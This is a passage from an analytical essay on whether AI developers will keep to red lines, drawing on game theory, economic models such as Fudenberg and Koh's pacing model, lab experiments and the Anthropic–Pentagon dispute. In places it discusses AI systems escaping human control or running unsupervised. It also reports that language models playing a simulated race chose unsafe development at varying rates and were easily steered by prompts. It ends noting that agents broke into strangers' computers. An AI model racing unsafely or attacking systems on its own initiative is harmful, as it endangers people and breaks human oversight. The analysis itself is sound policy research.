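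The disagreement is mostly about how large the danger is compared with the lead, which probably varies between red lines. A company that lets its AI agents run with little supervision may gain months on its competitors and bear a small part of the added risk, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma. A government deciding whether to build a system that it thinks has a one-in-five chance of escaping all human control may well be in the assurance game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model match 604 AI risks involving several parties to six standard games, and the model found a plausible fit with three games per risk on average. They had told it to be inclusive, which inflates the number, but a short description of a risk clearly isn't enough to tell which game people are in.

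### Whether a promise carries any information

If developers are in an assurance game, an easy solution seems to be for each to announce that it will hold back. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that expects others to believe its promise and hold back too also wants to keep it.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection to this in 1990, in a paper titled *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*. His example was an assurance game in which two players who cooperate get 9 each, two who play safe get 7 each, and if only one plays safe, that player gets 8 and the other gets 0. Suppose one player has privately decided to play safe. She would still like the other player to cooperate, because she would then get 8 instead of 7, so she would promise to cooperate. A player who really intended to cooperate would make the same promise, so the other player can't infer from it what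 she will do.

Aumann used "self-enforcing" in a more demanding sense than the one that applies above to red lines. He agreed that neither player gains by breaking the agreement if each is sure the other will keep it, but he argued that agreeing gives them no new reason to be sure.

The objection applies to the developers in the first table. One that plans to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races, so it has reason to encourage restraint in others. The same is true in Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, in those of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and in the RAND model, because a slower rival nearly always improves a developer's chances in a race. A call for everyone to slow down could therefore come from a developer that means it or from one that plans to race.

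One reply to Aumann is that his player has already decided before she speaks. A player who is still undecided, and who thinks her promise will be believed, would do better to make it and then keep it. On this view, it matters whether people speak before or after they choose.

The economist Gary Charness tested this in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, published in 2000. Pairs of participants played games with Aumann's structure, and one member of each pair could send a non-binding message about what he or she would do. When senders wrote the message before choosing, pairs reached the better outcome most of the time, contrary to Aumann's prediction. When senders had to choose before writing the message, the messages worked much less well, even though the receivers still hadn't chosen.

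A year later, Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton published results more favourable to Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* Both players could send messages, and the experimenters compared two assurance games. In one, the safe choice paid the same whatever the other player did, so a player who planned to play it safe had no reason to mislead the other. In the other game, as in Aumann's example, even a player who planned to play it safe wanted the other to cooperate. Without messages, play drifted towards the worse equilibrium. Messages helped considerably in the first game and much less in the second.

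So a promise can work even where Aumann's logic says it shouldn't, but less dependably than where nobody has a motive to mislead. Frontier developers are in a game where that motive exists, and their promises often come late. A company that has already bought the chips for its next model and told investors when to expect it is in much the same position as the senders who chose their move before writing their message. The laboratory evidence is limited, since the participants played for small sums and had no reputations to protect. A developer's public promise puts some of its credibility at stake. Katzke and Futerman count this as a weak commitment device, meaning an arrangement by which a party limits its own later choices so that others can rely on it. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to their survival.

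### Groups that want the same thing and miss it

In the best-known experiment on coordination failure, the participants' interests did not conflict. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran it with 107 participants in seven groups of 14 to 16, and published it in 1990 as *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In each of ten rounds, everyone privately picked a number from 1 to 7. Each participant's pay rose by 20 cents for every point in the group's lowest number and fell by 10 cents for every point in their own.

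Each participant earned $1.30 for the round if everyone picked 7 and $0.70 if everyone picked 1. But anyone who picked 7 earned only $0.10 if even one other person picked 1. Nobody could gain by picking a lower number when everyone else picked 7, so this was an assurance game with many players.

In the first round, 31% of participants picked 7 and only 2% picked 1, but the lowest number in a group was never above 4. The experimenters announced the lowest number after each round, and participants chose lower numbers in response. By the tenth round, 72% were picking 1, and the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups. Although participants all wanted the same outcome, they ended up with about half of what they could have earned.

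Van Huyck and his colleagues also had participants play in pairs. Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 settled on 7. Participants who changed partners every round showed no such pattern. With a familiar partner, a participant can show good faith by picking a high number for a round or two, at little cost, and the partner can see it and respond. In a group of 15, one person's high number doesn't raise the minimum.

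This bears on who should negotiate a red line. Where one careless developer can cause a catastrophe for everyone, safety depends on the least careful developer, much as the experiment's outcome depended on the group's lowest number. As a fixed pair, the United States and China have a better chance of keeping to a red line than half a dozen companies, some of which are new and may not last. But developers can talk to one another, and the participants couldn't. The participants also risked only pocket money, and higher stakes might make people either more careful or more suspicious.

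AI models don't reliably do better when they make the choice themselves. Cobben and colleagues gave 15 models high-stakes scenarios structured as assurance games. On average, the models made the choice that was best for everyone 57% of the time, with rates ranging from 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Checks instead of promises

If promises are weak evidence, developers and governments need another source of confidence. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the United States and China can find one without trusting each other. She proposes that they agree on early warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI itself or unusual jumps in the use of computing power, and commit to slowing down when these appear. She considers perfect verification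 impossible, but thinks it would be enough if cheating were likely to be discovered and had serious consequences when it was.

The expense would change the payoffs, as any penalty does. Verification alone doesn't change them, but it raises each side's confidence that the other will hold back, which is all an assurance game requires. States still rarely agree to verification, because inspections can reveal military secrets, as inspections of nuclear command could. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres, which would look different from civilian ones and which a country could keep separate from its military computers. They concede that the problem would get harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far less computing power.

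Inspections could also raise the risk of disaster if they reveal how capable each side is. When Armstrong and colleagues let each team in their model learn either its own capability or everyone's, the chance of disaster in the two-team race with an enmity of 1 rose from 50% to 67%. Teams that know they are behind, or that a rival is close, have more reason to cut corners. Wagman's warning signs would show whether a country is holding back, but several of them would also show how far ahead it is.

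## How large a shared danger must be before rivals slow down

The games in the previous section have fixed payoffs, but a developer's payoff from racing depends on how dangerous the race is and who bears the danger. A **private risk** falls only on the developer that takes it, as when a company rushes out a faulty product and loses its customers. A **shared risk** falls on all developers, whoever causes it. For example, an AI system that escaped human control might put every AI company out of business.

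The shared-interest argument should be strongest when a disaster would ruin everyone. How likely would such a disaster have to be before companies that care only about profit slowed down voluntarily?

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study this with a model of two competing firms. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. Safety research meanwhile advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. With a year as the unit of time, the model has these parts:

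- *A* is the capability of a firm's AI. It grows by one unit a year at full speed.
- *X* is the safety threshold, the highest capability that the world can handle without danger. It rises by *g* a year, where *g* is between 0 and 1, so a racing firm outruns it.
- *D* is how far the more capable firm is above the threshold.
- *λ* is the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. It is zero as long as neither firm is above the threshold. A hazard of 0.1 means a chance of about 9.5% within a year.
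- *α* is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more if they advance together.
- *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much less the firms value later profits than earlier ones.

A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, and pausing doesn't remove it immediately because existing systems stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

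**Pacing** means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In the model, two firms at the threshold pace by advancing at exactly *g*, which keeps the hazard at zero.

### When both firms do better by pacing

Suppose the two firms are level, exactly at the threshold, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it. If both race forever, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β* a year until a disaster ends it. A firm's expected discounted profit, in multiples of its current annual profit, is 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*). If both pace, profit grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no hazard, and this multiple is 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

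Pacing is at least as good for both firms when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

For rival firms to slow down, the hazard has to be at least as large as the growth each firm gives up when both slow down.

For example, suppose safety research advances at half speed (*g* = 0.5), *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.3, so that *α* − *β* is 0.2. Profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year if the firms race together and 0.1 if they pace together. The break-even hazard is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year. At that hazard and a discount rate of 0.3, each firm is worth 5 times its current annual profit either way.

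At half that hazard, each firm is worth 6.7 times its annual profit if both race and still only 5 times if both slow down. So both race, despite a 39% chance of a disaster within ten years that would wipe them both out. The aversion, knowledge and exposure premises of the shared-interest argument all hold, since neither firm wants the disaster, both know exactly how likely it is, and neither would survive it. But the extra profit outweighs the risk for them, so they would turn down even a perfectly enforced agreement to slow down.

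Other people might well want the firms to sign the agreement, because the calculation leaves out the harm a disaster would do to people outside the firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of that harm into account.

### Why the race can continue above that level

When the hazard is above 0.1, both firms would rather slow down together, but racing can still be an equilibrium. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead, exactly at the threshold, and its rival always races. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.25 a year. Its rival's progress continues to reduce its profit as before, and it avoids the hazard only until the rival catches up. Slowing down alone therefore benefits the leader only if the hazard is above 0.25.

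Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges, with cutoffs at (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. In the example, they look like this:

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster within ten years if both race | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39% | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 78% | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 95% | 2.5 | 5 | Only pacing |

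In the middle range, the firms play an assurance game, because each will pace if it expects the other to. The two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)*β* apart, which is the harm that one firm's extra progress does to the other's profit. Both firms avoid this harm if they agree to pace, but a firm that slows down alone still suffers it.

A red line at the safety threshold would therefore have a different effect in each range. At a hazard of 0.05, the firms would keep to it only if someone penalised them for crossing it. At 0.15, the line is self-enforcing, and each firm mainly needs to know that the other is keeping to it. At 0.30, the line is nearly redundant.

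Even then, the firms have to start near the threshold. If they start far above it, they would have to pause for a long time while their existing systems remained dangerous, and they may decide the wait isn't worth it. At a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched firms in the example would pause if safety research could catch up within about a year. If it needed longer, they would race on forever. At 0.25, they would wait up to about two years. Developers who would gladly have kept to a red line when they were close to it may therefore no longer want to once they are well past it.

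Pacing can also require the leading firm to give up its lead. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh construct, the firm that is behind races until it draws level, and both pace only after that. In one of their examples, a leader whose rival will never slow down earns slightly more by racing straight away (0.3448) than by pacing until the rival catches up (0.3396), and this difference is enough to keep the race going.

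Faster safety research reduces what a firm gives up by slowing down. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example above, the lower cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and the upper one from 0.25 to 0.1. Stiffer competition reduces only the lower cutoff. If each firm's progress hurts the other more (*β* rises from 0.3 to 0.4), racing together becomes less profitable, so the lower cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The upper cutoff stays at 0.25 because the firms have more to gain from a joint slowdown but no more reason to slow down alone.

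Fudenberg and Koh also allow the hazard to rise as the firms get further above the threshold. They use an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as profitable as it is under the rising one. Patience now matters, because the worst dangers come late in the race and impatient firms give them little weight.

### How long a firm can hide its progress

Developers usually have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it. In their setup, a model earns money, creates danger and becomes known to the rival only once it is deployed.

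Because of the lag, a firm can promise to pace, race in secret for *L* years and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but both firms now move at top speed, so the cheater keeps its lead until disaster strikes. A longer lag allows a bigger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives any lag if it is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than some maximum *L*\*. With the numbers above, the formula gives a maximum of about 1.8 years at a hazard of 0.15, but only about four months at 0.11, just above the lower cutoff. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint.

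Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside experts with ongoing access to a developer who could report on internal models before their release. This would shorten or remove the lag. The earlier problem, that inspections can reveal how close a race is, doesn't arise in the basic version of this model because the firms already see each other's capabilities.

A firm also benefits from learning quickly that its rival has *stopped*. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that stop permanently. The firm that holds out longer gains whatever it builds before it notices that the other has stopped. The faster it would notice, the smaller this gain, until holding out is no longer worth the danger of both firms advancing further.

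These results depend on several assumptions that favour restraint. There are only two firms, and both know the hazard and exactly where the threshold lies. The competition also has no finish line, unlike the RAND model, where the arrival of AGI serves as one, so a rival can always respond to cheating. A developer that expects one decisive breakthrough to settle the competition would be more tempted to race than these firms are.

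### An experiment with private risk

The people who run AI companies may not calculate like the firms in a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with people recruited online, 338 of whom were included in the main analysis. They played in pairs, each person representing a company in a race for technological supremacy.

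In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe moved a player one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

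Only a player who won or tied for first could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60% version therefore faced a 30% risk. The setback didn't affect the rival's earnings.

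Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions. The rules may explain why. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. That choice carries a setback risk of about 7% in the 60% version and 10% in the 90% version, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 100 in both. A player in that position can gain a lot by taking a small part of the maximum risk, so the size of the maximum makes little difference.

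At a maximum of 10%, the share of Unsafe choices was higher, at 64%. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this version later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant.

The rival's last move mattered more. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high after the rival had chosen it. Participants' general appetite for risk, which the experimenters measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict whether they chose Unsafe. So a cautious person may still take risks when a competitor does.

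The estimated size of this effect depends on the method. Some pairs play Unsafe a lot, which makes each player's choices seem to follow the other's. In an analysis that allows for lasting differences between pairs, a rival's Unsafe move raises the odds that the player chooses Unsafe next by only about a third, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is even weaker. The effect of a player's position is barely significant in one version of the main analysis and not significant in another. Players who were behind also had a special reason to choose Unsafe, since anyone who lost the race faced no setback.

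The experiment therefore tests a different situation from Fudenberg and Koh's model. Risk in the experiment was private, so each player's carelessness endangered only that player, whereas firms in the model share the risk. A careless firm bears only part of the harm it causes and can ruin a careful rival. Holding back protects a firm only if its rival holds back too. If private risk restrains people this weakly, one might expect shared risk to restrain them even less, but the experiment didn't test that.

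### The same race with AI models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. People in the original experiment chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

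Similar averages can come from very different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54%, but its choices depended little on the other player's last move. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, a far sharper response to risk than people showed. Most models also behaved much more uniformly than people, whose choices covered nearly the whole range.

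Pham and colleagues easily changed the models' behaviour by adding a sentence describing the company's executive. The share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher, depending on the model, when the sentence described the most risk-loving executive than when it described the most cautious one. The human participants' measured taste for risk had made no difference.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models may have done better. Still, the results are weak evidence of what an AI company would do, and rather better evidence of how much an AI agent's caution in such a race depends on its instructions.

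### When everyone loses together

Climate researchers have run the experiments that most closely resemble a shared catastrophe. In a 2008 study by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, groups of six students tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. Each student had €40 and could pay part of it into a common fund over ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, that everyone lost it.

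A student's fair share was €20. If the other five paid theirs, a student who also paid kept €20 for certain. A student who paid nothing kept an average of €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%, so cooperation was clearly worthwhile only at 90%. Even at that risk, only five of the ten groups reached the target. One group in ten did so at 50% and none at 10%.

A large shared danger made restraint possible but didn't guarantee it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. Some groups at 90% came close to the target and still lost nearly everything, although all their members knew the odds and would have been better off if the group had paid.

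These students knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people don't know this. They found that cooperation was unaffected when people were uncertain how bad the catastrophe would be, but collapsed when they were uncertain where the threshold for catastrophe lay.

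In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested how much uncertainty about a threshold groups could face and still cooperate. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15.

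In some groups, the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the others, a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150 after everyone had contributed. A selfish student should contribute the last expensive chip if it reduces the expected loss by more than its cost, which is €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chance falls by only 5 points, which is worth €0.75. Avoiding the catastrophe is therefore an equilibrium if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. If it is wider, the students are in a prisoner's dilemma.

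| Threshold | What the ten groups achieved | Students who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four avoided it for certain, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None avoided it, though one reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

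The size of the catastrophe and the average threshold stayed the same throughout, but moving each end of the range of possible thresholds by just five chips changed the outcome. It also changed how far students could rely on one another's pledges, which they announced before contributing. When the threshold was more uncertain, they used pledges mainly to get others to contribute more.

People show less restraint when the threshold is uncertain, because no single step is clearly the one that crosses it. A student who holds back one chip adds only slightly to the danger, and so does a developer that makes its model slightly more capable. Ten people who reason this way can cross the threshold together, although each would have stopped if they had known where it was.

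Barrett wrote in an earlier paper on climate treaties that when staying clear of a known threshold is worth enough to each country, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." According to the shared-interest argument, AI red lines would hold for the same reason. That requires developers to know fairly precisely where the danger begins.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it could escape human control, and researchers have no agreed range like the one the students were given. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, cooperation suffered most when participants didn't even know the probabilities of the possible thresholds. Groups did better when some members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

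People cooperate more when they know there is a threshold somewhere than when the harm grows gradually, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. So warning developers about a possible point of no return may help a little, even if nobody can locate it.

A red line can give developers a definite place to stop, even though it doesn't settle where the real danger begins. But a developer may doubt that going slightly past the line would do any harm, so something other than fear of catastrophe has to keep developers from crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg reach the same conclusion about the climate. They argue that countries need penalties, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, when the threshold for catastrophe is too uncertain to deter anyone.

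### What such experiments can show about companies

Barrett and Dannenberg changed only the range of the threshold in their laboratory game, so that change very probably made cooperation collapse. The history of the AI industry can't isolate a cause in this way, because no one can rerun it with different thresholds.

But frontier developers differ from students playing for a few euros. Some differences could make developers more careful. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, and can sign contracts or let inspectors in. Their managers might die in a catastrophe, while the students risked only €15. Other differences could make developers less careful. They answer to investors, compete for far larger prizes, and have to estimate risks that the experimenters told the students. They may also have spent years persuading themselves that their own project is the safe one.

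The percentages therefore don't carry over to companies. The results don't show that half of all AI races will end well if the risk is 90%, or that developers can tolerate exactly 15.8 units of uncertainty, and it isn't clear what those units would be.

The experiments are more useful as a test of the general logic of the shared-interest argument. If a common wish to avoid disaster were enough, the students should have succeeded. They knew the odds, could see one another's pledges, and had agreed on nothing more difficult than buying chips. Yet in Barrett and Dannenberg's three most uncertain versions, all 30 groups failed to secure their own safety. Companies might still succeed, but they would need something the students lacked, such as inspections, penalties or better knowledge of where the danger lies.

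## Not wanting a catastrophe is different from refusing to risk one

The shared-interest argument assumes that developers want to avoid a catastrophe, and few people doubt this. But their decisions are about whether to test a model for another month, let agents work overnight without supervision, or train on tasks that nobody has checked. Each of these decisions makes a catastrophe only slightly more or less likely, and the faster option usually brings the developer an almost certain benefit.

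A driver who speeds to catch a flight doesn't want to crash either, but speed limits still change how people drive.

### When the gain exceeds the expected loss

Three quantities matter to a developer deciding whether to cross a red line:

- *G* is what the developer gains by crossing.
- Δ*p* is how much crossing adds to the probability of a catastrophe.
- *L* is the developer's own loss if the catastrophe happens.

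A developer that weighs only its own expected gains and losses crosses the line when

*G* > Δ*p* × *L*.

This condition doesn't include *H*, the total harm to everyone. If *G* is the only benefit, crossing leaves people as a whole worse off whenever Δ*p* × *H* is more than *G*.

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model without an expensive safeguard. The release would add 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of harm, somewhat less than a year of the world's economic output. The developer can lose at most $1 trillion, the company's whole value. Its expected loss is therefore 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, which leaves an expected net gain of $9 billion. The expected harm to everyone is 0.001 × $100 trillion, or $100 billion, which is ten times the developer's extra earnings.

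This developer would accept an added risk of up to 1%, where its expected loss equals its gain. If it had to count everyone's losses, it would stop at 0.01%. Its interests conflict with other people's when the risk is between those two figures. Above 1%, it would hold back anyway, so a red line would be redundant. Below 0.01%, crossing the line would do more good than harm on this calculation, but a red line would still forbid it. Proponents can defend this prohibition by arguing that nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, and developers do disagree about them.

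Small risks add up when developers take them repeatedly. If five developers each make ten releases like this one, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5%. Yet each developer has about a 99% chance of causing none with its own ten releases, so it will probably conclude afterward that it judged the danger well.

The developer in this example would hold back if it cared enough about other people to count a dollar of harm to them as more than about nine cents of harm to itself. Some developers may well care that much. But they would then be holding back out of concern for others, which the shared-interest argument was not supposed to need.

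### Why a developer's own loss is smaller than the harm

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. Once the damage exceeds the value of the company, further damage costs them nothing, so a $100 trillion catastrophe deters the shareholders of a $1 trillion company no more than a $1 trillion one. The largest developers are about that size. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic had laid out a path to more than $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A start-up worth $5 billion has much less to lose, since its expected loss from a 0.1% risk of ruin is only $5 million.

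Smaller accidents also hurt mainly outsiders, unless courts make the developer pay. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) predicts high punitive damages if anyone sues OpenAI over harm its agents caused, because employees had warned executives beforehand. Marcus has long criticized the company, and this is his opinion, not a legal finding. If courts awarded such damages, developers would have good reason to prevent any accident that victims could trace to them and whose damages they could afford to pay.

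An earlier launch also tends to pay off within months, while a catastrophe may be years away. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the market's likely reaction discourages even a sincere company from slowing down. AI stocks fell in the week after the heads of several leading developers called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed his company's share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which relieved some of the pressure. But Basu reports that OpenAI was still looking for at least $30 billion from private investors.

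Managers' interests can differ from their company's. Executives take the blame for the visible losses when they delay a launch, but they will probably never have to answer for skipping a precaution, because most small risks come to nothing. Even the risk of dying in the catastrophe might not deter a purely selfish manager. If she owns 1% of the company in the example, crossing the line earns her about $100 million and adds 0.1 percentage points to her chance of being killed. She would refuse only if she valued her life at more than $100 billion.

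Managers can also be more cautious than investors would like. Anthropic gave prospective shareholders the unusual warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders take the danger seriously, but they were still raising money to continue developing the technology, and investors who accept that risk also accept it on behalf of everyone who didn't invest.

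### Five red lines compared

Red lines differ in how much a developer would gain by crossing them and how much it would itself lose. The interests of states, which would have to enforce the lines, also differ from one line to another.

| Red line | Developer's interest in keeping it | State's interest in keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway replication | Strong, but more independent agents sell better | Strong, except perhaps for cyber weapons |
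| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Strong, at the price of some legitimate customers | Strong where terrorists and rivals are concerned |
| Autonomous hacking | Mixed | Mixed |
| Mass surveillance | Weak, and mostly a matter of values and reputation | Often none |
| Autonomous weapons | Weak, and mostly a matter of values and reputation | Weak unless rivals also hold back |

An AI system that copies itself onto other people's computers earns its developer nothing, and the developer may be unable to recall it. But developers are tempted to take steps that make this more likely, because customers pay more for agents that work longer, with wider access and less supervision. Basu describes how OpenAI presented a range of more persistent and independent products on 29 September 2026, while it was still struggling to contain the risks of its existing agents. States have no use for a runaway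 AI system either, but they have accepted similar risks with weapons. Stuxnet, a self-spreading program that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and then infected computers around the world.

Developers' own interests match the red lines most closely on weapons of mass destruction. Hardly any revenue comes from people who want to start an epidemic, and no government wants terrorists to succeed. Still, Martin mentions an Anthropic report on users in unnamed countries who tried to use Claude, the company's AI model, for research that could help with biological weapons. Refusing such users costs a developer some business, because filters strict enough to stop them also block legitimate biologists. The developer again has to weigh probabilities when deciding how strict to make the filters.

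Security teams need the same hacking ability that criminals want, so that they can find flaws first, and developers therefore build it, test it and sell it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company gives some partners a model without its usual safeguards against hacking. Intelligence agencies also want such systems, as long as their enemies don't have them. The Beijing statement's red line forbids the ability itself, so both developers and states have reasons to cross it deliberately.

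Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons don't threaten the developer's survival. A company that supplies them gets paid, while the people the state watches or attacks bear the harm. A developer's restraint comes from its own values, its reputation and the risk that its employees will leave.

A government might give up autonomous weapons if its enemies did the same. But states direct surveillance largely at their own populations, so a government that wants it gains little from another government's promise to stop. An international red line on surveillance therefore can't rely on the reciprocity that makes restraint possible in an assurance game.

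### A state that wanted what a developer refused

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the US military's use of Claude, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company had no general objection to military work. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

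Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept this term, and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and his department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

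Anthropic's refusal led to a ban that could have cost it billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, played down the damage and said that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The military could therefore still turn to Anthropic's competitors, even though Anthropic kept its red lines.

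The Pentagon argued that the limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered these uses. But accepting redundant limits would not have restricted the department any further, and it was prepared to lose a supplier over these two. Anthropic also thought the limits had made little practical difference. In a statement reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei said they had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude. So either the department wanted to be able to cross these lines later, or it objected to a company drawing them.

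Officials emphasised their objection to a company setting the limit. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that a military can't plan properly if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. These are serious objections to a limit that a company writes into a contract, but they would be much weaker against the same limit in a statute or a treaty.

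The courts have split. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider in October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case.

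Whatever the courts decide, the dispute gives the next developer another reason to cross a red line, which is to avoid a penalty from its own government. The shared-interest argument is about what developers want, but a state can want something else and can punish developers that refuse. On surveillance and autonomous weapons, some states would therefore have to enforce a red line against themselves.

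### Break-ins that nobody wanted

Runaway behaviour is a fairer test of the shared-interest argument, because no developer or government wants AI agents to attack strangers' computers on their own initiative. It still happened at several companies in 2026.

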